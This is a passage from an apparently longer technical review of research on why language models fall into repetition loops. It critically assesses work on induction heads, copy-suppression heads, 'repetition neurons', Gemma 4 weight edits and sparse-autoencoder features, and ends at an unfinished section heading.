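Wang and colleagues write that the descaled model followed repetition counts accurately up to 512, while the original model repeated without control. Their results for a target of 512 fit this claim poorly. They list 118.9 under the logarithmic rule and 186.7 when they divided by t instead. If these are counts of the repeated word, as their description suggests, the model stopped far short of the target under both rules, and the logarithmic rule, which they recommend, missed by more. Multiplying the heads' output by a constant 0.5 did not control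 repetition at all.

Weakening the induction heads changed the output, which is some evidence that they contribute to repetition in this task. However, Wang and colleagues report no control in which they weakened an equal number of randomly chosen heads by the same amount. Such a control is needed to show that induction heads are special, because weakening many heads might shorten the output of almost any model. The paper reports that the perplexity of the generated text (a measure of how poorly a model predicts it) barely changed, from 2.21 to 2.25. This is a weak check for damage, because repetitive text is easy to predict and has low perplexity.

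An attention head can also be needed for a behaviour without explaining it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, finds that a head can be necessary for a behaviour on one prompt, and restoring its output can repair the behaviour there, without that output producing the behaviour on another prompt. Descaling tests whether weakening the heads reduces repetition, but not whether strengthening them would start a loop in a text that had none.

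The descaling results are also limited to one model and to repetition that the task required, whereas the crater loop arose without being requested. Mahaut and Franzon argue that loops with different origins depend on different mechanisms, so descaling may not work on both.

Shuxun Wang, the first author, withdrew the paper in December 2025 with the comment "Need to be refined". *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey published three months later, still uses the paper's theory to explain how induction heads produce repetition. Until someone repeats the experiment with proper controls, it is safer to say that induction heads probably contribute to loops than that they are the main cause.

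### Heads that work against copying

Some attention heads lower the probability of tokens that have already occurred. Olsson and colleagues noticed a few in their models with more than 16 layers. These heads attended to the same token an induction head would, but lowered its logit instead of raising it.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail what one such head, L10H7, does in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Small. For example, given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers wrongly predict another "love". L10H7 attends back to the "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

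An induction head's query depends on the current token, and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. L10H7's query instead depends mainly on the token that earlier layers predict. If that token is already in the context, the head attends to it and lowers its logit.

McDougall and colleagues checked both parts of this account in the weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they tested which token the head would attend to most if that token were the predicted one. In 95.72% of cases, it was the same token. They also found that for 84.70% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's own logit is among the ten it lowers most.

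To find out how much of the head's behaviour this covers, they removed everything else it does. They kept its attention only on earlier tokens that the model was strongly predicting, and kept only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' logits. They then compared the result with mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over many texts:

effect explained = 1 − (change when only copy suppression remains / change under mean ablation)

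Each change measures how far the model's predictions move from the originals. Over a large sample of web text, the result was 76.9%. This is much stronger evidence about what a head does than the toxicity ratio, because it combines the weights with an intervention on ordinary text, but it applies to only one head in one small model.

Copy suppression also makes ablations of copying heads harder to interpret. McDougall and colleagues used unfinished sentences about two people, such as one in which John and Mary go shopping and Mary then hands some milk to someone, so the next word should be "John". When they ablated three heads that copy "John" to the output, later heads partly made up for the loss. L10H7 and a second suppressing head had less copying to suppress, which accounted for 39% of this compensation. Ablating an induction head could trigger the same response, and the change in the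 output would then be smaller than the head's original contribution.

A model with suppressing heads can still loop. Zhang and colleagues recorded their Byron loops in GPT-2 Small, which contains L10H7. One reason is that suppression lowers a token's logit without ruling the token out. If copying heads add 8 to a token's logit and suppressing heads subtract 3, the token's odds are still about 148 times what they would have been without either. A head can also subtract only a limited amount, because its attention weights add up to one however many copies there are. L10H7 also can't respond to copying in the last layer, which runs after it.

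Training may leave suppression weak when it is most needed to break a loop. Lowering the logit of "love" improves predictions in ordinary text, where the word is usually wrong, but after ten identical sentences the repeated token is usually right, and strong suppression would make predictions worse. This is a conjecture, since McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when suppression becomes active or how strong it is in different contexts. Testing it would require comparing the outputs of copying and suppressing heads as the number of copies grows.

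## Do particular neurons drive repetition?

Feed-forward neurons also add to the logits, and a model has far more of them than attention heads. LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 1,024 attention heads and 458,752 neurons. If a small number of these neurons cause loops, switching them off might stop repetition with less damage than weakening whole heads, which also do useful copying.

*Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) introduced the term "repetition neurons" for neurons that contribute to repeated output when a language model translates. At about the same time, Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for such neurons in ordinary text and defined them more simply, as neurons that are much more active after a loop has begun than before it.

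### Finding neurons that respond to loops

Hiraoka and Inui studied three English models with 2 to 3 billion parameters (Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B) and one Japanese model. They sampled ten opening tokens at random and generated the rest of each text with greedy decoding. For each model, they collected 1,000 texts in which the same ten tokens occurred three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. One text from Gemma-2B, about shopping for a black hat, keeps repeating "I'm not sure if it's the right one for me".

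The onset of a loop is the point where the repeated sequence begins for the second time. For every neuron, Hiraoka and Inui computed

score = mean activation in the 30 tokens from the onset − mean activation in the 30 tokens before it

where both means cover all 1,000 texts. As an invented example, a neuron with a mean activation of 1.0 before the onset and 1.6 after it has a score of 0.6.

Only a few neurons had very high scores. In Gemma-2B, the top four became more and more active as the repetition continued, much as the probability of a pasted sentence rises with each copy. In all four models, more of the top 0.5% of neurons (about 1,475 in Gemma-2B) were in the last layer than in any other, with a second peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle-layer neurons detect repetition and the last-layer neurons make the model copy. In the larger Gemma-7B, however, the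 neurons were mostly in the last layer.

A neuron's score and layer don't show that it causes repetition, because a neuron can respond to repeated text without making the next repetition more likely. The score doesn't account for the neuron's output vector, so a very active neuron can rank high even if it barely affects any logit. It also fails to identify neurons that normally suppress repetition and become less active when a loop starts.

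### Switching the neurons off

To test for causation, Hiraoka and Inui took 100 new looping texts per model and had the model continue each one with the repetition neurons' activations set to zero from the onset of repetition. This reduced the number of texts with repetition by up to 25%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had less effect. In one text, Gemma-2B had listed the features of a house as a series of questions and then repeated "The driveway?" without end. With the top 600 repetition neurons off, it generated one question about the driveway and continued in normal sentences.

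In Gemma-2B, computing the score over 10 or 15 tokens instead of 30 made the method work better, and the reduction reached 35%. That was the best result from a search over many settings, so the reduction might be smaller on new texts. Switching off the neurons had less effect in Gemma-7B than in Gemma-2B.

Random neurons are a weak control because most neurons are nearly inactive at any given token, so setting a random one to zero changes very little. Repetition neurons are active in loops, so setting them to zero probably changes the residual stream much more. A fairer control would be to set to zero neurons that are as active as repetition neurons in the loop but were just as active before it.

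Setting a neuron to zero also removes more than its response to the loop. In the example above, it removes an activation of 1.6, of which only 0.6 appeared with the repetition. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that this can be misleading. Yavuz tested a small Qwen model on questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero made almost no difference. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the activations they had on other questions, almost nothing changed. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, and the model depended on that constant signal whichever city the question was about.

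The corresponding test for loops would set each repetition neuron to its average activation from before the repetition began. If the loops still stopped, the rise in activation would matter. If they continued, setting the neurons to zero had probably removed something the model needs in all text. Earlier evidence suggests these neurons have other uses, because switching them off raised perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text. The increase was moderate in the English models but larger than the increase from switching off random neurons.

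The intervention also began when the model had written only one copy, so it tests whether a first repeat grows into a loop. The neurons that affect this may not be the ones that keep a loop going after ten copies.

### Switching neurons on

Hiraoka and Inui also tried to cause loops. For each model, they took 100 texts that did not repeat and added 1.0 to the activation of each chosen neuron from the 51st token onwards. The more repetition neurons they activated, the more texts became repetitive. Activating random neurons also produced many repetitive texts, though fewer.

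The result for random neurons means that a transformer easily falls into repetition when its activations are disturbed, even if the disturbed neurons have no special connection with loops. Loops that appear after activating a chosen group of neurons are therefore weak evidence that the group has a special role in repetition. The evidence for repetition neurons is the difference between their effect and that of random neurons.

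Even that difference may partly reflect the size of the disturbance. Adding 1.0 to a neuron's activation changes the residual stream more if the neuron has a longer output vector. Many repetition neurons are also in the last layer, where no later layer can compensate. With 500 repetition neurons active, Gemma-2B's perplexity on Wikipedia text exceeded 100, compared with 18.34 for GPT-2 on the same texts. That is severe damage, and damage seems to be enough to cause loops. Separating the two explanations would require random neurons that come from the same layers as the repetition neurons and change the residual stream by the same amount.

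One example does suggest that the intervention specifically encourages copying of earlier text, rather than just damaging the model. Gemma-2B was writing about stainless steel sinks when the intervention began. It finished its current sentence, then started to copy sentences it had written before the intervention. But this is a single example, and Hiraoka and Inui did not show the effect of intervening on random neurons for the same passage.

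### Neurons and induction heads together

If induction heads find the text to copy and repetition neurons respond to those heads, the two should be in related layers. The layers matched only partly in Gemma-2B and did not match strongly in Pythia or LLaMA. Hiraoka, Inui and Nhi Hoai Doan then ablated both the heads and the neurons, mainly in LLaMA-3.1-8B, in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*.

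They again let the model continue 100 texts that had originally looped, and switched components off from the onset. Ablating repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers reduced repetition by up to 40%. Ablating the 3% of attention heads with the highest prefix-matching scores also reduced it sharply, but removing more heads made it increase again. Removing randomly chosen heads also reduced repetition somewhat.

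Doan and colleagues take the rebound as a sign that only a small subset of heads is responsible for repetition. But if the other heads played no part, removing them as well should not have raised it. The rise may come from damage to the model, since random disturbances caused loops in the earlier experiment. The larger groups may instead have included heads that suppress copying, which Doan and colleagues could not rule out because they selected heads only by where the heads attend. Measuring what each removed head adds to the logits would help decide between these explanations.

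Repetition neurons and induction heads also matter for in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in the prompt. Doan and colleagues gave the model ten labelled examples and asked it to label one more. In one task, sequences such as "XHXH" had the label "Foo" and sequences without a pattern had the label "Bar". Ablating 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers lowered the share of patterned sequences that the model labelled correctly by 38 to 68 percentage points, depending on the task. Ablating the same number in a middle group of layers lowered it by at most 7 points. Removing the top 3% of induction heads reduced it by 53 to 77 points, while removing random heads reduced it by at most about 5.

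Neurons that Doan and colleagues identified from loops therefore also affect tasks that involve no loop, so "repetition neuron" is a somewhat misleading name, at least for those in late layers. Their role in these tasks is less clear. After the ablations, the model often did better on sequences without a pattern. A general shift towards answering "Bar" would produce both changes, and neurons near the output could cause such a shift without helping to recognise patterns.

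Ablating the induction heads and repetition neurons together lowered correct labels by more than 90 points in three of the five tasks. Doan and colleagues conclude that induction heads detect the pattern and then activate the repetition neurons. But if the neurons acted only on a signal from the heads, removing the heads would stop it, and removing the neurons as well would change little. The extra loss suggests that the neurons also get information from elsewhere, or that enough induction heads remained to keep part of the signal.

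Doan and colleagues recommend switching off repetition neurons in the middle layers because this reduced repetition while largely preserving in-context learning. Translation tests in LLaMA-3.1-8B support this. Switching off the middle-layer neurons changed BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, by less than 1 point, while switching off the late-layer ones lowered it by 3.6 to 12.0 points. The late-layer neurons did not have a similar effect in Qwen2.5-7B or LLaMA-2-13B, where BLEU never fell by as much as 1 point and sometimes rose.

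### Permanent edits to Gemma 4

These experiments used older models and changed activations while the model was running. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) instead edited the weights of four of Google's Gemma 4 models, E2B, E4B, 26B and 31B. They wanted an alternative to the repetition penalty, a decoding rule that lowers the scores of tokens already in the text. A strong penalty stopped some loops but also interfered with valid repetition. With the penalty at 1.30, at least 20 of 30 Rust programs that E4B wrote contained invented or invalid code, because the model had to avoid commands it had already used.

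The Gemma 4 models loop when asked for long factual lists, even with sampling. Lazaridis and colleagues used eight such prompts, including the 88 constellations, the 151 original Pokémon and the episodes of *The Wire*. They ran each prompt with eight random seeds, with and without written reasoning before the answer, and allowed up to 1,536 tokens. The E2B model looped on the constellations in 7 of 8 runs without reasoning. In one of those seven runs, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the next 41 were all "Volans", still numbered correctly up to 88.

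Such a list doesn't fit the formal definition of a loop because its numbering changes. The detector therefore looked for either a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens repeated exactly at least three times at the end of the output, or four consecutive lines that were identical apart from numbering and formatting. In a check against human judgements of 81 outputs, 88% of the loops it reported were real, and it found 82% of the loops that people had identified.

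To find neurons worth editing, the team recorded one looping run per model. They switched off each layer's attention or feed-forward output in turn to see which layers affected the repeated token. Within a promising layer, they then ranked the neurons by

score(n) = −Σₚ aₙ(p) × ∂ log P(loop token) / ∂aₙ(p)

Here aₙ(p) is the neuron's activation at position p, and the derivative is the rate at which the log-probability of the loop token changes with that activation. Each term estimates how the log-probability would change if the activation were zero. For example, an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.1 give −0.2, so switching the neuron off would lower the token's probability by about 18%. Neurons with a negative total support the loop, and those with a positive total oppose it.

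Unlike the difference in activation that Hiraoka and Inui used, this score accounts for a neuron's effect on the prediction. It is still only an estimate, so Lazaridis and colleagues tried many edits and chose among them by running complete generations. The edits set a neuron's output vector to zero, changed its length, or reversed its sign. In the 26B model, most of the feed-forward computation takes place in "experts", separate blocks of which the model uses only a few for each token, so Lazaridis and colleagues disabled whole experts instead.

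In E2B, zeroing the three layer 10 neurons that most supported the loop reduced the number of loops from 13 to 4 in 128 runs. In those four, the model got stuck on other constellations. Reversing the sign of just one of these neurons removed all 13 loops. That neuron was not necessarily the only cause, because a reversed neuron works against the loop and can offset other neurons that still support it. If the neuron had been adding 1 to the logit of a repeated token, zeroing it would remove that 1, while reversing it would subtract a further 1.

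### Held-out prompts and random edits

The team had chosen the edits because they worked on these prompts and seeds, so they then tested the same edits on six new prompts with eight new seeds, again with and without reasoning. Four of the new prompts were rewordings of lists that had caused loops, and two asked for the US states and the chemical elements. Across the four models, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 runs.

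They also made five random edits per model, changing the same number of neurons or experts in the same layers in the same way. These are much better controls than edits to neurons drawn from the whole model, because they match the layer and the operation.

| Model | Selected edit | Loops on original prompts, of 128 | Loops on held-out prompts, of 96 | Fewer loops than all five random edits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
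| E2B | 1 neuron reversed, 1 amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 | Only without reasoning |
| E4B | 3 neurons set to zero | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 | Yes, in both modes |
| 26B | 3 experts disabled | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 | No |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons set to zero | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 | Only with reasoning |

The strongest result is for E4B, where editing three of 430,080 neurons worked much better than every random edit. The result for 31B with reasoning is more mixed. The unedited model looped in 13 of 48 runs, and the selected edit reduced this to 3, but all five random edits also reduced looping, to an average of about 8 runs. Changing arbitrary neurons in the same layer may therefore account for nearly half of the apparent benefit, although with so few runs some of this could be chance. In 26B with reasoning, disabling random experts worked about as well as disabling the selected ones.

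Hiraoka and Inui found that activating random neurons could cause repetition, while here some random edits seem to have reduced it. These results are compatible because a disturbance can change what a model generates next, and whether that starts a loop or ends one depends on what the model would otherwise have generated.

The single-neuron edit to E2B removed every loop on the original prompts but was less effective on the held-out prompts, where Lazaridis and colleagues counted 4 loops with the edit and 6 without it. The edit stopped five loops and caused three new ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The two-neuron edit in the table removed more loops, but with it E2B finished its answer naturally in 81 of 96 runs, down from 90, and gave shorter lists.

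None of the edits caused a statistically detectable loss on general benchmarks. But the evidence on repetition comes from only six prompts, and every held-out loop occurred on a reworded version of an original prompt. When the team accounted for variation between prompts, they still found an overall reduction, but they could no longer rule out zero effect for any individual model.

The edits also worked less well when the larger models were allowed longer outputs. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the unedited 31B model ended in repeated text in 26 of 48 runs on the hardest prompts, and in another 6 it kept correcting itself without reaching an answer. With the edit, runs ending in repetition fell to 12, but runs of unresolved self-correction rose to 26, so total failures rose from 32 to 38. The 26B model showed a similar shift. The self-corrections often concerned a fact the model seemed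 unable to recall, such as an episode title, which an edit that discourages repetition cannot supply.

Small edits also had some effect outside the Gemma family. In Qwen3.5-4B, reversing 100 neurons reduced loops from 74 to 42 on 400 new prompts, though it also caused 24 new loops. Training the model on preferred alternatives to looping tokens removed all 74.

### Unstable rankings and misleading layers

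If a fixed circuit produced these loops, the same neurons should rank near the top whenever a model loops. Lazaridis and colleagues tested this by comparing neuron rankings in six looping runs each from E4B and 31B. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For runs from the same prompt, the average correlation was only 0.056 in E4B and 0.122 in 31B. The layer with the strongest effect in these runs was never the layer they had edited.

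Two runs from the same prompt shared about 10% of their top 100 neurons in E4B and 20% in 31B, compared with about 1% or less expected by chance. But runs from different prompts shared almost as many, so this small overlap had little to do with the particular list. The shared neurons could be a small general set of repetition neurons, or just a few neurons that strongly affect many predictions.

The search for the 31B edit raised the same issue. Lazaridis and colleagues combined the top 1,000 neurons from a *Firefly* loop with the top 100 from a loop on *The Wire*, and only 38 were in both sets. Editing the combined set removed all 13 loops on the original prompts with reasoning. Editing 1,000 neurons from a single combined ranking left one loop, while editing only neurons that ranked high for both shows left 9 to 11. The weaker result from the shared neurons may mean that each list has its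 own neurons, or only that the shared sets, with 10 to 33 neurons, were too small. The researchers rightly do not claim to have found separate circuits.

Surprisingly, the best neuron edits in E2B were in layers 10 and 12, even though switching off parts of later layers could greatly reduce the probability of a repeated token. In a loop on "Scorpius", the model gave the token "Scor" a probability of 0.99997. Switching off the feed-forward part of layer 13 lowered this to 0.017, and switching off parts of layers 14 and 15 lowered it to almost zero. Yet editing neurons in these layers worked less well, and in layer 15 it could make loops worse. Setting the key neuron in layer 10 to zero at the loop position changed the probability by less than 0.0001.

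Lazaridis and colleagues explain this by saying that the neuron gives a tiny push at each position, and that these pushes add up over hundreds of tokens. That may be right, but their measurement does not show that each push is tiny, because near a probability of 1, even a large change in a logit barely changes the probability. A fall from 0.99997 to 0.99987 is only 0.0001, but it reduces the token's odds from about 33,000 to 1 to about 7,700 to 1, a change of roughly 1.5 in logits. The neuron could therefore have a sizeable effect at a single position that the test would miss. Measuring logits early in the loop, before the probability gets close to 1, would be more informative.

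Like repetition loops, factual recall shows a mismatch between where a behaviour is visible in a model and where editing works. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they measured how much information about it each layer carried and how well an edit to that layer could replace it. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the measured information raised this only to 94.8%. Edits worked well at some layers regardless of where the fact appeared to be stored.

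### What "responsible" can mean

Hiraoka and Inui infer from their ablations that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem, and ask what causes the other 70%. These shares only make sense if each loop has a single cause. Suppose either of two groups of neurons can sustain a loop on its own. Switching off one group then removes no loops, so its share is 0%, even though switching off both would remove them all. If loops need both groups, switching off either one removes every loop, and the shares add up to 200%. A 25% reduction in repetition therefore measures the effect of one intervention, not the share of repetition those neurons cause.

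Substitutes of this kind are common in other tasks. Yavuz tested groups of 12 neurons on two-step questions, such as one leading from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. Replacing their activations with those from the first step could change the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". In 17 of the 28 cases where a full group changed the answer, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change it alone. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) likewise found that several different explanations of a network could meet the same criteria. The E2B runs that moved to another constellation after the zeroing edit are consistent with loops having substitutes too, but don't prove that they do.

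Repetition may also involve too many neurons for a list of them to describe it well. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly each neuron's activation correlates with repetition in models that generate protein sequences, and found the correlation spread over many neurons rather than confined to a small specialised set. These are correlations in a different kind of model, so they can't establish whether the same is true for text. They do show why editing a few neurons could work even if those neurons are only a small part of what happens in a loop.

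For now, a neuron can be called responsible for repetition in a limited sense if changing it reduces loops in a particular model and kind of prompt, and reduces them more than the same change to other neurons in its layer. The three neurons in E4B meet this standard on the lists that Lazaridis and colleagues tested. Before calling them part of a repetition circuit, one would also want evidence that they rank high in many different loops, and that strengthening them causes loops more often than an equally large disturbance elsewhere does. The unstable rankings in Gemma 4 count against the first condition. Hiraoka and Inui's activation experiments did not control for the size of the disturbance, so they don't establish the second.

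## Can sparse-autoencoder features turn repetition on and off?

A single neuron may be the wrong unit for describing repetition. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) explain in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and that representing one concept often takes many neurons. A common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share them. Switching off a neuron would then damage several concepts without fully removing any of them.

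### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to describe a model's activations using parts called features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained such autoencoders for every layer of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Each describes a stream vector of 4,096 numbers using about 64,000 features, of which at most 50 or 100 can be active at one position.

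Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, give the standard formulas. The encoder computes an activation for every feature i from the stream vector x, and the decoder rebuilds x from those activations:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here wᵢ holds the feature's input weights, bᵢ and c are learned constants, and dᵢ is the feature's direction in the stream. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty for having many active features. Instead of using this penalty, the Qwen autoencoders keep only the largest activations and set the rest to zero. Suppose only two features are active at the word "Jack", one for first names with activation 3 and one for violence with activation 1. The reconstruction is then c + 3d(names) + d(violence).

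To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of one feature's direction to the stream and let the remaining layers run as usual:

x′ = x + λdᵢ

A positive λ amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. In the example, adding 6d(names) would have roughly the effect of raising the names feature from 3 to 9.

A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs a model's activations exactly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. The features can therefore miss things that the model uses, possibly including part of what drives a repetition loop.

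### Searching for features that cause repetition

Yao and colleagues looked for "repetition features" in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using autoencoders that other groups had already trained. Their search had four steps:

1. They chose the layers to search. In a prompt such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack", the repeating token is "Jack" and an alternative is "Jackson". The difference between the two tokens' output directions gives a direction in the stream that favours "Jack". For each layer, they took the dot product of its activation with this direction, using eight prompts of this kind. They kept two layers per model, all in the last third or so of the network.
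2. They amplified each feature in those layers, one at a time, while the model answered questions. They set λ to 1.5 to 2 times the original activation level, which they judged strong enough to have an effect without wrecking the output.
3. They scored each answer for repetition.
4. They called a feature a repetition feature if the score reached 0.4, a threshold they based on human judgements of 100 pairs of texts.

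The repeat score depends on how often each distinct word occurs:

score = Σ fᵂ over words that occur more than once / Σ fᵂ over all words

Here f is a word's count and W is a weight. With W = 1, "He hit Jack Jack Jack" scores 3/5, or 0.6. The score ignores word order, so using "the" and "of" many times raises a text's score even if it has no loop. The score can also miss repetition that a reader would notice. One steered answer contained "dear god please help me! I am so confused about this!" twice in a row and scored only 0.35.

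The three question sets were requests for lists, academic questions and simple factual questions. For each layer and set, Yao and colleagues list 10 to 14 repetition features, which they amplified or deactivated together. As a control, they amplified equal numbers of "common features", chosen at random from those that had scored below 0.4. The table gives the average repeat scores on the list questions.

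| Model and layer | Unchanged | Common features amplified | Repetition features amplified | Repetition features deactivated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 11 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
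| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

Amplification also raised the scores on the other two sets, from 0.15–0.25 to 0.39–0.58. Deactivation changed the average score on these sets by at most 0.03. Yao and colleagues reasonably suggest that these answers contained little repetition to remove.

A few features produced much of the effect. Amplifying only the most influential 10%, about one feature per layer, raised the GPT-2 score in layer 9 from 0.37 to 0.55. This makes it unlikely that the selected features passed the threshold by luck. Luck was a concern because GPT-2's unchanged score was already close to 0.4 and the search covered tens of thousands of features. Enkhbayar (2025) warns in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* that screening so many candidates will produce many apparent discoveries by chance.

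### What this selection can prove

Yao and colleagues selected the features because amplifying them causes repetition, so the high scores under amplification mostly confirm the selection. The common features are a weak control because they qualified by not causing repetition. They do show that steering at this strength doesn't always make a model repeat itself, but not that the selected features are related to repetition that occurs without steering.

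Ordinary features can pass the same test if λ is large enough. Arad and colleagues steered Gemma-2 models with a feature for hair. At a suitable strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd with messy hair, but at a higher strength it wrote "hair" over and over. At that higher strength, the test would wrongly classify the hair feature as a repetition feature. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise reports that token repetition is a common failure when steering is too strong.

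Many of the features on the lists from Yao and colleagues look like ordinary content features. Their descriptions include personal names, dates, mathematical symbols, *Game of Thrones* and Wi-Fi, but not repetition. A Gemma feature for durations made the model answer a physics question with a long string of "period", "periods" and "time", much like the hair example. In each layer, only one or two features appear on the lists for all three question sets. The lists would probably be much more alike if the features controlled repetition in general.

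Excessive steering towards a topic does not explain every case. Amplifying one feature, which normally responds to names of places or people in a speaking context, made a model repeat the question it had been asked, "Can an object have a negative distance traveled? Why or why not?" The repeated words have no obvious connection with the feature. Amplifying it could have affected copying specifically, or it could have disturbed the model more generally, as when Hiraoka and Inui made models loop by activating random neurons.

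Yao and colleagues would need two further results to show that these features cause natural loops. The features would have to become more active when a model starts looping without steering, and removing them would have to reduce loops on prompts not used to select them. Their main experiments do not measure the first, but the deactivation results supply part of the second. Setting an inactive feature to nearly zero changes almost nothing, so the drop in repetition on list questions suggests that at least some of the features were active in the answers that repeated themselves.

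But a feature for names or films would be active in most lists of songs and films, whether or not the model was looping. Removing it could reduce repetition just by making the repeated title less likely. In one example, GPT-2 was asked for famous English songs and kept listing "The Godfather". With the repetition features off, it stopped repeating that title and gave a more varied list, including "Gone With the Wind" by Eminem.

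The deactivation test also lacks two controls. Yao and colleagues report no scores for deactivating an equal number of common features. This comparison matters because Lazaridis and colleagues found that random edits to Gemma 4 reduced loops. Yao and colleagues also tested deactivation on the same question sets they had used to find the features, and they describe no held-out prompts. Deactivation did not always lower the score, either. In layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, deactivating the top 10% of repetition features raised the score on list questions from 0.29 to 0.36.

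Turning the features off was sometimes no better at reducing repetition than changing the decoding rule. In a separate comparison on the list questions, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.13 with the features off and 0.14 with ordinary top-p sampling. Turning them off had a clearer advantage in Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.13 with the features off and 0.19 with top-p sampling.

### Features that respond to repetition

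The Qwen Team selected features of Qwen3-8B that became more active when the model fell into endless repetition by itself, then steered them. Amplifying these features increased repetition and suppressing them reduced it. This is better evidence than a search by amplification alone, because the team selected the features using natural loops and then tested separately whether steering them affected repetition. The features were also active in harmless repetition, so permanently suppressing them could interfere with text that ought to repeat. The team instead amplified them to produce endless repetition, which is otherwise rare, and used the outputs as negative examples in reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones).

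Gao and colleagues had already found a feature that responds to repetition in GPT-2 Small. They trained many autoencoders on layer 8 in different ways and examined the most frequently active features by hand. One feature that kept recurring was active on about 20% of tokens, and most active in highly repetitive text, such as series of dates, chapter numbers, chess notation and exact repeats of a phrase. But when they looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones, the texts usually seemed unrelated. "Repetition" therefore describes only the feature's strongest activations, and switching it off would affect a lot of ordinary text.

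Gao and colleagues describe when this feature is active, but not whether it causes the model to repeat anything. Their autoencoders also saw only 64 tokens of context at a time, too few to contain a long loop. They mention two other GPT-2 features that may matter for loops. One promotes copying capitalised phrases, as an induction head would. The other activates when an unexpected token breaks a repeated pattern, and it makes further breaks more likely.

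The features that respond to repetition may well differ from those that cause it. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models and gave each feature two scores. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens its direction represents, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes those tokens. Few features scored high on both. Input scores were high in early layers, and output scores were high in late layers. Searching for repetition features by amplifying features in late layers, as Yao and colleagues did, is therefore likely to miss features that detect repetition and pass the signal on.

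### Do the same features appear in another autoencoder?

If a repetition feature disappears when the autoencoder is retrained, there is reason to doubt that it is part of the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random initial weights. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across initializations. They conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a definitive list of the features a model uses.

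The features an autoencoder learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared small training runs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference run on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstructions were good long before most features matched, so good reconstruction does not guarantee reproducible individual features.

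Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) are less pessimistic in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that the features that reappear in independently trained autoencoders carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features have little effect individually, but together they reflect a small set of dimensions that does reappear. Each autoencoder divides these dimensions into features differently. If repetition used two such dimensions, one autoencoder might assign most of the signal to a single feature, while another might split it between two. Turning off one feature would then work well with the first autoencoder but only partly with the second, even though the model is the same.

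Yao and colleagues used only one autoencoder for each layer they searched, so some of the individual features they found may not be reproducible. The evidence for reproducibility is stronger for the GPT-2 repetition feature, which recurred across autoencoders trained in different ways. However, Gao and colleagues identified it by inspection and report no measure of how closely the versions matched.

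### One direction in diffusion models

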